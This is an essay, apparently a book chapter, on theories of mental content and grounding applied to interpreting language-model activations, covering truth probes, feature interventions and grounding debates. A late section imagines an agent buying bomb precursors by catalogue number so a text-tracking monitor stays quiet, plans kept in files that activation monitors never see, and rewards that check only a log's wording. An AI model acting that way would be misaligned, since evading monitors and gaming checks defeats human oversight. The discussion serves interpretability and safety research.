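
Theories that define content by information also have trouble explaining error. If the state represents truth, it is wrong about ten sentences: five false ones that switch it on and five true ones that don't. But it could instead represent an artificial property that covers exactly the 50 sentences that switch it on, and then it is never wrong. The state carries a full bit about that property, so if a state represented whatever it carried the most information about, error would be impossible. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, trace this difficulty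 to Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. If a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs usually trigger, a theory of content has to explain why the state wrongly represents a dog instead of correctly representing "a dog or a badly lit horse".

On Dretske's account, a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of a learning period. After that, it can occur in the wrong circumstances and be mistaken, so its content is not the same as the information it carries. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) locates the account's difficulty in this learning step. Applying the step to a language model is harder still, because developers train the model in several rounds and it isn't obvious which round ends the learning period.

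The information a state carries can therefore change with the range of inputs, even if nothing inside the model changes. On Dretske's account, however, a state's content is fixed once learning is over, so a new situation can make the state wrong without changing what it is about.

### Function and history

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander argue that a state's content depends on its function, which is whatever it did that led natural selection to preserve it. Toads, for example, have a perceptual state that responds to small, dark, moving objects, and toads with that state caught more flies. For Neander, the state represents small, dark, moving things because its function is to respond to them. Millikan focuses on the systems that use the state. Snapping at such objects helped toads survive only when the objects were edible, which suggests a content closer to "food". If a rolling pebble triggers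 the state, the toad has represented it correctly on Neander's account but wrongly on Millikan's, so even a complete evolutionary history doesn't settle the content unless we also choose between the two accounts.

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can take the place of natural selection in a language model, since a configuration of weights survives because it reduces the model's prediction error. This gives a reason to suspect that the state in the example represents "often asserted" rather than "true". Early training rewards a model for predicting what people write, and information about what people often assert is at least as useful for that as information about what is true. Later training that rewards correct answers could give the same state a new function.

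Shea, a philosopher at the University of London, has a broader theory of this kind. He holds that representations are internal states that stand in a usable relation to the world, such as correlation, and interact with one another in ways that help a system perform a task. Either natural selection or learning can establish the task. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that this theory is hard to apply to language models, because their early and later training have different objectives and it is unclear whether learning from examples within a prompt also helps establish the task. If it does, a state could gain a new function, and so a new content, during a single conversation. If only changes to the weights count, the state keeps the content that training gave it in every context.

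Donald Davidson's Swampman is the standard objection to theories that rely on history. Lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally produces a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person. The copy walks and talks like the original, but it has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything. A strictly historical theory implies that its internal states represent nothing. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, because the copy can apparently hold a conversation.

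According to Landau and Keren, Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but holds that it acquires content as it interacts with its surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. This reply works less well for a model. If a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of a trained model, and those weights never changed afterwards, the model could acquire content only if learning within a prompt counts.

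Nobody will obtain a model this way, but the case shows what a historical theory adds for someone reading activations. The random model and the trained one would have identical activations and give identical answers, so a researcher could predict both equally well. History matters only when the researcher wants to call some of those answers mistakes. On these theories, the activations alone don't provide the standard of correctness needed to say that a state is wrong about a sentence rather than correctly representing something else.

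### Use

Other philosophers look at how a system uses a state. Smith applied Ludwig Wittgenstein's view of meaning as use to features. Wittgenstein was thinking of shared practices, which he called language games. The word "check", for example, is used differently in chess and in a restaurant. Conceptual role semantics similarly identifies an internal state's content with its role in the system's reasoning. For instance, a state means "and" if the system infers it from two separate claims and can infer either claim from it. Harding reports that several researchers regard this as a natural theory for language models, though it needs an addition to connect a state with things outside the model.

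On this view, the state in the example represents truth if the model uses the sentence as a premise and rejects whatever contradicts it. "Often asserted" is the better label if the state makes the model more likely to write "as the saying goes".

Use theories allow a state's content to vary with context, but how much it varies depends on how much of the state's use we count. For example, a model might use the same state to choose its premises when it answers questions and to choose what a character would say when it writes fiction. The state has two contents if we count each practice separately, but one fixed, complicated content if we count its whole role across every context.

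### Do different minds form the same concepts?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that different cognitive systems, including people and machines, converge on the same abstractions. This may seem unlikely if meaning depends on use, because use differs from one practice to the next. But if the hypothesis is right, a model's concepts would already resemble ours, which would make them easier to read.

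*Wittgenstein’s Language Games and the Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post that Chris Leong produced with GPT-4, uses the concept of language games to argue against this idea. It argues that because meanings depend on practices, which are diverse and keep changing, there is no single set of abstractions for minds to converge on. In the comments, Wentworth replied that the hypothesis is about concepts, not words, and that one word can point to different natural abstractions in different contexts.

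His reply defeats that version of the argument, because the uses of a word can vary while the concepts stay the same. A better version, also from the comments, is that people's purposes influence which concepts they form. One commenter accepts this but expects a weak form of the hypothesis to be true, because most systems share some purposes, such as continuing to exist. Another expects the hypothesis to fail for moral concepts, because there may be infinitely many valid moralities. That would be a problem for safety researchers, who care a great deal about whether a model's concept of harm matches their own.

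Measurements of convergence haven't settled the dispute. Landau and Keren discuss the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues that larger models become more alike because they all approximate the same reality. Huh and colleagues compared which inputs different models treat as similar, and found more agreement among larger and better models. But in 2026, Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models also have more chances to agree by accident. When they corrected for this, many of the earlier effects disappeared, though some local similarities remained.

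Landau and Keren argue that even genuine convergence between models would not reveal what they represent. Two models trained on the same internet text could both develop a state that represents "often asserted", and their agreement would not make that state represent truth. Shared concepts would not imply fixed content either, because a direction might express different concepts in different contexts, as the word "bank" does.

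### The best overall interpretation

W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist among speakers of an unknown language, who say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit part", and the linguist could make either translation fit by adjusting the translations of other words. Quine concluded that when several complete translations fit all the evidence, nothing makes one of them correct. Donald Davidson added a principle of charity, under which the interpreter should prefer interpretations that make the speakers mostly right and reasonable. David Lewis held that a person's beliefs and desires are those that make the best overall sense of their behaviour, and that interpretations should favour natural properties over artificial ones.

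Lewis's preference for natural properties offers an answer to the disjunction problem. "True" is a more natural property than an arbitrary list of 50 sentences, so it is the better content even though the state carries less information about it. But the preference doesn't help much in choosing between "true" and "often asserted", which are both fairly natural.

These theories allow the same state to mean different things in different contexts if that makes better sense of the model as a whole. Suppose the state is also on, in a detective story, for sentences that are true only in the story. One researcher could say that it means "true" in ordinary text and "true in the story" in fiction. Another could say that it means "true according to the text at hand" everywhere. Both descriptions fit the same scores, so the interpreter has to choose the one that fits the better overall account of the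 model. The second description shows how easily a researcher can save the claim that content is fixed by choosing a vaguer label. That label may be less useful to a safety researcher, who may have wanted to know what the model treats as true rather than what the current text implies.

Davidson and Lewis wrote about interpreting whole people, mainly through what they say and do. Applying their approach to a single direction inside a model extends it, and different interpretations of that direction could be equally good if the interpretation of the rest of the model were adjusted to fit each one.

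### Harding's criteria and Yetman's conditions

Few interpretability researchers will wait for philosophers to agree. Harding therefore takes requirements that many theories have in common and turns them into experiments. She starts from a task, which is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good the outputs are. The activations that a model produces across the task represent a property if they meet three criteria:

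- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The model uses that information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation.** An activation can, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

If a probe predicts a property well from a model's activations on examples it has not seen, the activations must carry at least a certain amount of information about that property. But this doesn't show that the model uses the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction between whether a feature can be decoded from an activation and whether the rest of the computation uses it.

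A researcher can test whether a model uses information by removing it and checking whether the model performs worse in the expected way. In Harding's example, a model continues "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the activation represents whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two verbs to about 50% each. A change to 99% for "was" and 1% for "were" would not count, because the model would still be using the information that the subject is singular.

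The intervention must also leave everything else unchanged, which is difficult because one activation can carry information about many properties. A researcher who removes information about grammatical number might also damage the model's analysis of the sentence's structure, and then attribute the result to the loss of number information. Harding's control condition guards against this by requiring that probes for the other properties give the same predictions before and after the intervention.

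Researchers can test for misrepresentation by correcting a suspected error in a model's representation and checking whether its output improves. Suppose a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation so that probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more grammatical, the misrepresentation helps explain the original error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies Harding's criteria to a small network that compares items in pairs, and suggests that the network gives a wrong answer because one part represents two different items as the same.

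Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, proposes four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a feature, without claiming that every representation must meet them:

- **Information.** The state carries information about the feature.
- **Exploitability.** The system is able to use that information.
- **Behaviour.** Using it enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to the feature, which means that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour.
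- **Role.** The state is one of the causes in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman illustrates these conditions with a map of Toronto. The map carries information about the city's streets and also about the ink at the factory that printed it. A driver uses the information about the streets to find the way but doesn't use the information about the ink, so the map represents the streets and not the ink. If the owner could use the map only to soak up spilled milk, it would fail the exploitability condition.

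The two frameworks overlap a good deal, but Harding holds that a state represents a property relative to a particular task, and Yetman objects that this makes representations explain too little. Owning a map of Toronto should explain why someone can drive between any two places in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. Yetman therefore ties representation to property-related behaviour in general.

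A safety monitor needs what Yetman describes, because it has to work in situations that nobody tested. But experiments usually provide what Harding describes, evidence about one set of inputs. Yetman also concedes that no behaviour is robust in every environment, and that explanations in terms of representation therefore depend partly on context. A sculpture, for example, can represent someone in a gallery and serve as a paperweight on a desk. On both accounts, a state may represent a feature in one setting and not in another.

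They also disagree about misrepresentation. Harding includes it because wrong representations help explain failures. Yetman leaves it out, arguing that a representation doesn't explain success or failure without the procedure that uses it. A driver who always holds a perfect map upside down will reliably get lost, and one whose map is right only about the highways will do well by staying on them.

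These cases show that accuracy and success don't always go together, but they don't show that a state can represent something without being able to misrepresent it. Calling the second map wrong about the side streets means that it misrepresents them. Harding's criterion requires only that such mistakes be possible, and she accepts that they don't always make performance worse. Without the possibility of error, it would be hard to distinguish a state that represents truth imperfectly from one that represents something else perfectly.

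Neither framework guarantees a single answer. In the sample of 100 sentences, the state could meet all of these requirements for both "true" and "often asserted". Yetman explicitly leaves aside the question of what determines a state's content.

### Separating truth from repetition

In practice, the researcher can test the candidates on sentences for which they differ. Some truths are rarely asserted, such as an obscure fact about a minor river, and some falsehoods are often asserted, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains. Suppose the researcher adds 50 sentences of each kind to the original 100. The table shows how many sentences in each group of 50 would switch the state on in three possible outcomes, and how much information the state would carry across all 200.

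| | Follows truth | Follows repetition | Follows both in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, often asserted | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| True, rarely asserted | 45 | 5 | 25 |
| False, often asserted | 5 | 45 | 25 |
| False, rarely asserted | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Information about truth | 0.53 bits | 0 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Information about "often asserted" | 0 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.12 bits |

The original sample contained only the top and bottom groups, where the three outcomes are identical. The new groups separate them, but the researcher needs all four groups. In the two middle groups alone, a state that follows repetition would still carry 0.53 bits of information about truth, because a sentence would be more likely to be true when the state is off. Mutual information measures how strongly two things are connected, regardless of direction.

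Interventions can then show which property the model uses the state to track. The researcher could switch the state on for a sentence that is both false and rarely asserted, then ask the model whether the sentence is true and whether people often say it. If only the answer about truth changes, that supports interpreting the state as "true", while a change only in the answer about frequency supports "often asserted". If both answers change, the model may use the state for both purposes, or the intervention may have altered more than the researcher intended.

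The researcher has to separate truth from "often asserted" in the data before trying to separate them inside the model. The two properties have identical labels in the original sample, so a probe for one would learn exactly the same thing as a probe for the other. Harding's control condition requires an intervention that changes one probe's predictions without changing the other's, and no intervention could do that if the probes were identical.

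A negative result, where removing a state doesn't change the model's answer, is harder to interpret. Yetman points out that if two states are each sufficient to produce an answer, removing only one will not change the answer, even though the model may have used both. Researchers can check for this by rerunning the model with different combinations of states removed.

Even a clear result rules out only the rival interpretations that someone has thought of. A state that passes these tests for truth might still represent "stated in reliable sources", and researchers would need another set of sentences to rule that out.

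### Replacing Texas with California

The best-known intervention of this kind is in Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

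"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers built a replacement model in which 30 million transcoder features take the place of the MLP neurons. They traced which features contributed to the answer and grouped those with related meanings by hand. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin operated alongside this two-step reasoning.

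They tested this hypothesis about the original model by intervening on that model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

For the main test, the researchers ran a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas, and recorded the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that weren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

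The experiment is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate state, and that this state does more than make "Austin" likely in general. Šekrst and Geld (2026) value it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* because the test is independent of the explanation. If the labels had been wrong, the model could have answered with something other than "Sacramento". The swap is also some direct evidence that the features have fixed content, since features from the Oakland prompt had the expected effect in the Dallas prompt, although the two prompts differ by only one word.

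Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The features belong to the replacement model, as Šekrst and Geld note, so we are still partly assuming that they correspond to parts of the original model. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees some of the effects one feature has on another, and they treat the change in the model's final answer as the most important check. They present the Dallas example as a success, and say their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

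Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, extended the work to 100 questions about capitals and to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model. Another language model grouped and labelled the features, and in 97 cases it labelled a group as the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely and doubling its strength made it more likely, even for questions Gemma had got wrong. These results make it much less likely that Dallas was a lucky example. However, the labelling model was given the question and Gemma's most likely answers, so it may have labelled a group "Texas" partly because they implied that middle step.

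Neither experiment shows that the intermediate state represents Texas. It might represent "the place whose capital is Austin", and the corresponding California state might represent "the place whose capital is Sacramento". The swap would produce the same result under either interpretation, because both experiments used only questions about capitals. In Harding's terms, the evidence is relative to that task.

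Researchers could test these candidate meanings by asking other questions about the state containing Dallas. If the California features represent California, replacing the Texas features with them should also change the model's answer when the prompt asks for the state's largest city or the nearest ocean. Each success would make a narrow label like "the place whose capital is Sacramento" less plausible, but it would not show whether the features represent the actual place or only the way people write about it.

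## Are the representations about the world or only about text?

A feature labelled "Texas" could represent the place or only how people use the word. The two are hard to tell apart in a model that learned about Texas entirely from text. Grounding is whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about, and philosophers disagree about whether text alone can supply it.

### The dictionary and the octopus

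In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could have meaning of their own, and not just the meaning people give them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where unfamiliar symbols are defined by more unfamiliar symbols. A person who already speaks another language might just manage it by drawing on that language and on knowledge of the world, as cryptologists have done with ancient scripts. Someone with no first language would go from entry to entry without learning what any symbol referred to. Harnad thought a program that manipulates symbols purely by their shape is in the same position as this second learner.

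His solution was to connect the simplest symbols to the senses. To use the word "horse", a system would first need copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensors, and then a detector for the features that distinguish horses from donkeys and everything else. The word would name whatever the detector picks out, and the system could combine such names into more complex symbols.

Thirty years later, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. They define form as any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs:

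M ⊆ E × I

Each pair (e, i) joins an expression e to a communicative intent i that a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. When someone says "Open the window!", their intent concerns an actual window.

Bender and Koller then imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and never sees the islands, but it learns to predict how B will reply to A, then cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. But when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus cannot connect "coconut" or "rope" with any object, so it repeats a compliment that B used to send in reply to similar messages. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks,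 the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and something outside language.
2. A language model learns only from expressions.
3. Expressions alone don't contain enough information for a learner to work out what they are related to.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller also predict that a sufficiently sensitive test would expose such a system, because people keep finding new things to talk about and no system could memorise a reply to all of them.

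The prediction has held up poorly as models have improved. When Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, an early language model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" A few years later, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) noted in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that models often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. These answers don't refute the sceptical conclusion, since an octopus might produce all the right words and still mean nothing by them, but they do remove the easiest way to check it. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) still describes that conclusion as the most commonly accepted view.

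The second premise is true by definition, because Bender and Koller use "language model" only for systems trained purely to predict text. They accept that other kinds of training data could teach a system some meaning, so their argument doesn't directly cover today's chatbots, which developers also train on human judgements and often on images. Their argument is also about whether a model understands what speakers intend. The philosopher Iwan Williams points out in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models* (2025) that whether a model has internal states about coconuts is a separate question, although the octopus thought experiment raises a similar doubt about it.

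Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Bender and Koller defend it with a second example, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. They take the meaning of a program to be a function from its inputs to its outputs, and they argue that a model that has never seen a program run could not learn it. They concede that some of the code consists of unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. But they argue that a learner could use the tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

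This answer looks weak, because a model that has to predict what follows "add(2, 3) should equal" will do better if it learns to add, even if nobody tells it what a test is. The example does show why coconuts are a harder case, though, since training text can include the output of a Java program but not a coconut.

### Five things called grounding

Part of the disagreement arises because people use the word "grounding" in different ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five uses, which the table illustrates with a representation of dogs.

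| Kind of grounding | What it connects the representation to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's representations of how dogs look, sound and move |
| Relational | Other words or concepts, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other people in a conversation mean by "dog" |
| Epistemic | A store of information about dogs |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the question concerns only referential grounding, because the other four kinds connect representations to one another without explaining how any of them comes to be about dogs, for example. This includes Harnad's own solution, sensorimotor grounding. They imagine a brain implant that records everything a person perceives and does. A network trained on millions of these recordings could learn to continue them as convincingly as a language model continues text. Its concepts would have rich connections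 to sights, sounds and movements, but it would still learn only from records that people had produced. They regard the difference between these recordings and text as one of degree, although the recordings would carry far more information about the world.

The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) sets two conditions for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. These conditions combine the informational and historical theories of content.

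The first condition is the easier one to meet. People write about the world they live in, so their text carries information about it, and a model trained on that text can learn some of this information. The model's connection to the world is indirect, but so is people's connection to many of the things they think about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others.

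For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on the training that follows text prediction. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness. A second model learns to predict the rankings, and its scores guide further training of the first. Whether an answer is truthful depends on the world, so this training favours internal states that carry information about the world. If such a state later contributes to a false answer, it has failed at its function and misrepresented the world.

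The weak point is that human feedback rewards answers that raters believe, which are not always true. This makes no difference for the capital of France. But if most raters believe that people use only 10% of their brains, training will favour states that help the model repeat the mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a state can have the function of tracking something and still often be wrong, like the state that makes a prey animal flee when no predator is there. This comparison doesn't fully answer the objection, because the prey animal's state evolved under the threat of real predators, which ate the animals that failed to notice them. Human feedback selects for raters' approval, so a model's state could have the function of tracking that approval.

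Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is stronger for models whose success in training depends on what happens in the world. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they point to robot-control models that developers train on images, language and movements together, so that training preserves some internal states because they help the robot achieve a result. They also suggest, more tentatively, that text prediction may be enough in a few areas. A model that learns to predict legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the position on the board, because the position determines which moves are legal. Board games resemble Java in this respect because a list of moves completely determines the position, whereas no text completely determines the state of the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that only referential grounding matters for language models but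 argues that the problem remains unsolved.

### Reference through other people

Externalists about reference think a model needs much less. On their view, a speaker can refer to Napoleon without having met him or knowing much about him, because the name has come down through a chain of speakers that began with people who did meet him. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) describes two applications of this idea to language models. Mandelkern and Linzen hold that the words in a model's inputs have a history of referring to things, which makes the inputs more than bare strings. Koch uses Saul Kripke's theory of names to argue that a model's words can inherit reference from its training data, at least for names and some related terms. The octopus would then refer to coconuts, because it got the word "coconut" from A and B.

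*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects to a version of this reply that it discusses in connection with the philosophers Cappelen and Dever. In this version, a vector refers to its dominant causal source, the thing causally responsible for most of the information associated with it. Millions of people are called Muhammad, but a model has a single vector for the name. That vector may have no dominant source, or its dominant source may be a famous boxer. In the second case, this version implies that a model telling another Muhammad his credit score is talking about the boxer.

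The objection works against the vector that a model assigns to the name before its first layer, because that vector is the same in every text. It works less well against later layers, where attention has added information about the customer and the bank. An externalist could say that the later activation refers to the customer because this particular conversation caused it. But this reply gives up the idea that the name's vector has one fixed referent, and it requires an account of which causes determine reference. The same paper points out that causes are everywhere and that most effects don't represent their causes.

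Even if externalism is right about what a model's words refer to, it gives little help to someone trying to work out what a direction in the model's activations represents. The name "Napoleon" in a printed book refers to Napoleon, though the book has no internal states to interpret. A model's word "bomb" could likewise inherit its reference to bombs from human usage, whether the model's internal states track bombs or only the words that usually occur near "bomb".

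### Relations among concepts, and Newman's objection

Piantadosi and Hill instead look for meaning inside the model. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), they hold that a state gets its meaning from its relations to the system's other states, so text alone can teach a model a good part of what words mean. This view applies conceptual role semantics to language models, and for some words it seems to be enough. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that relations to other expressions may fully determine the meaning of "and", but they doubt that this extends to words for things, because indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent and only some of them fit our world.

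Anders Søgaard argues that the relations inside a model fit our world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports his argument that patterns among objects and properties show up in writing as patterns of words that occur together. A model that learns these word patterns would therefore acquire a structure that mirrors the patterns in the world. For example, in 2021 Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour terms produced in three language models with a standard three-dimensional map of how people perceive colours. Terms for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The correspondence was modest but statistically significant.

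A correspondence of this kind is a mapping that preserves relations. If f assigns a thing in the world to each internal state, and R is a relation between states, then some relation S between the things must satisfy

R(a, b) if and only if S(f(a), f(b)).

The mathematician Max Newman showed in 1928 why this condition is too easy to meet. Suppose three states in a model represent Lisbon, Rome and Athens, and lie along a direction in that order, from west to east. We can instead assign the first state to a teaspoon, the second to the Moon and the third to Napoleon, and define S to hold between two of these things exactly when R holds between their states. The three things then have the same structure as the three states. We could do this with any three objects, in any order. Ten states can be paired with ten objects in 3,628,800 ways, and each preserves the structure if we define S this way.

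Newman was criticising Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world, but his objection applies equally to models. We can respond by allowing only relations that we have independent reasons to care about, such as distance or similarity in colour. This rules out the teaspoon but not text, which is the most serious competitor. If the use of colour words mirrors the colours, a model whose states mirror the use of the words will also mirror the colours as a side effect.

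### Williams's test

Williams therefore asks which correspondence a model exploits, and he sets two requirements. The first is that the relation between the internal states must causally affect later processing. For example, slight differences in the colours of neurons might happen to match some pattern in the environment, but they represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

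An experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick suggests that some relations in language models, such as the offset between a country and its capital, can influence what the model writes. They extracted the vector that a model added when it moved from "Poland" to "Warsaw", then added it while the model was processing other countries. The model produced "Beijing" for "China" and "Mogadishu" for "Somalia", though the intervention had no effect in 37% of cases.

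The second requirement is that the model's success depends on how closely its states match the structure in question. Distances in a frog's brain might by chance match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that match could not explain how the frog catches flies.

Applying this requirement to a language model means deciding what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków but hardly anybody has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails at naming the capital but succeeds at predicting what people write. Williams uses the model's training to decide which of these is its task. Text prediction rewards the likely word even when it is false, so a model with no other training has the task of producing likely text. Human feedback can favour an answer because it is true, so a model trained in this way can also have the task of getting the facts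 right.

Deployed chatbots have usually had both kinds of training, so this answer has the same difficulty that Shea's theory has with models trained in several rounds.

### What a map in the activations shows

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations that place names produced in two families of language models, Llama 2 and Pythia. The probes could recover where the places were, and other probes recovered the dates of events. These results show that the activations carry this information, but not that the models use it.

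Chen and colleagues, whose experiment Williams examines in detail, trained probes on two other models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, to predict a city's latitude and longitude from the activations. They then gave the models prompts such as "Tokyo is located in the country of" and altered the activations so that the probe's estimate moved either closer to the city's true coordinates or further away. The models became much worse at naming the country when the estimate moved away, and slightly better when it moved closer. The researchers attributed the small size of the improvement to the models already performing close to their best.

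The large drop in performance is less informative than the small improvement, because pushing an activation in almost any direction may do damage. The improvement is harder to explain that way, so it is some evidence that the models use a state that corresponds to location.

Even so, the experiment doesn't show that the state is about location. Williams notes that both models had learned only by predicting text, so on his account Chen and colleagues should have measured whether the altered models produced more likely words, but they measured whether the answers were correct. They also tested only whether the state corresponds to the cities' actual locations. People tend to mention neighbouring cities together, so statistics about place names also contain a rough map, and the intervention may have improved the state's match with that map as well as with the real one.

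Williams proposes adjusting the match to the world and the match to text separately, which is possible wherever the two differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". A researcher could shift a model's states towards the true country-capital pairs, or towards the pairs people mention most, and see which change helps the model more. Until someone runs this comparison, the map is compatible with both interpretations.

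A state that a model learned from text need not be about text. Someone who learns from an atlas that Osaka lies west of Tokyo has a belief about two cities, not about the atlas. The argument from form is persuasive partly because it is easy to confuse where information came from with what it is about.

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, who drew small grids out of text characters and showed language models a few examples of which positions counted as "left" or "right". GPT-3, the largest model, could then apply related words to new grids, even when the researchers had rotated the whole scheme, but the smaller models could not. The grids were themselves text, so the experiment doesn't connect the words to physical space. But it suggests that once a model has learned how the words relate to one another, examples of a few may be enough for it to apply the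 rest. An octopus with the same ability might need only a few labelled photographs to work out which object was the coconut.

### Reference in profiles

All these accounts concern how a representation attaches to a thing. Rhee thinks this picture is too simple even for people. He proposes that a word has a referential profile, an organised set of ways to identify something, tell it apart from other things, draw inferences about it and correct mistakes. A question about capitals uses one part of the profile for "Paris", a question about the Louvre uses another, and "Paris, Texas" requires a different profile. Two people can talk about the same city while thinking of different things, provided their profiles overlap enough for each to correct the other.

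Rhee holds that language models may have a derivative form of reference along these lines. People's dealings with Paris leave traces in what they write, and training turns the recurring traces into numerical patterns. The surrounding text then determines which patterns become active. He argues that such profiles must be spread across many parts of the network, so no single neuron or direction would contain the whole profile for Paris.

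If Rhee is right, a direction could behave differently in two contexts because different parts of the profile are active, even though the model represents the same city in both. A researcher would then be wrong to conclude that the referent had changed. But the proposal doesn't explain what makes a profile about a city rather than about writing on the city. A model can distinguish Sherlock Holmes from Hercule Poirot, draw inferences about Holmes and accept corrections, and its profile of Holmes may be richer than its profile of most real detectives. Real detectives differ from Holmes in that they stand at the start of the chain of use, so Rhee's account still depends on the externalism it sets out to extend.

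### Bombs and descriptions of bombs

If two states respond to exactly the same inputs and have the same effects, it makes no practical difference to safety monitoring whether they refer to things in the world. The dispute matters when it identifies situations where interpreting a state as about the world predicts different activations than interpreting it as about text.

Suppose researchers find a direction that scores high whenever a user asks a chatbot how to build a bomb. It might track bombs or descriptions of bombs, and these tests can't distinguish the two because every such request also describes a bomb. The two kinds of direction could score differently once the model acts through tools. An agent that handles purchasing might order chemicals by catalogue number over several days, without any message that describes an explosive. If the model had worked out what the chemicals were for,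 a direction that tracks bombs would score high, but one that tracks descriptions would stay low, and a monitor relying on it would miss the danger. The direction that tracks descriptions would also raise a false alarm if the same agent edited a thriller that describes a bomb.

Researchers can deliberately create harmless conflicts of this kind. For example, they could give an agent a log that records a successful backup and a file list that shows no backup. A state that represents the backup itself should match the file list, while one that represents the log's contents should match the log. The test is limited because if the log and the list are wrong in the same way, even a state about the backup itself will be wrong.

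Training on tool use could push a model's states towards tracking either the world or text, depending on what developers reward. For example, rewarding an agent only when a backup exists favours states that track backups, but if an automatic check only searches the log for the word "successful", the reward favours states that track that word.

Coelho Mollo and Millière add two complications. First, a model's states may track features that matter for prediction or reward but match no human concept, so a "bomb" state might cover most explosives but leave out some that nobody thought to test. Second, in a system that combines a model with external memory and tools, it isn't obvious which component holds the representation's content. If the purchasing agent keeps its plan in a file and reads back one line at a time, the file could describe a bomb while no single activation represents one.

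## Can probes find what a model believes and when it lies?

A lie detector for language models has to compare what a model claims with what it treats as true. The claim can be read from the output. To find what the model treats as true, most researchers have used linear probes, hoping to find a direction in the model's activations that shows whether it takes a given statement to be true.

### How researchers train and test a probe

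To train a truth probe, researchers run statements that they know to be true or false through a model and record an activation for each. They usually take it at the last token, where attention has gathered information from the whole statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use a standard version of the method. They subtract the average activation μ from each activation h and fit a vector w in the formula

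p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. For example, a score of 0 becomes 0.5 and a score of 2 becomes 0.88. Training adjusts w in small steps to bring p close to 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, without changing the language model. The trained w is the truth direction for that layer.

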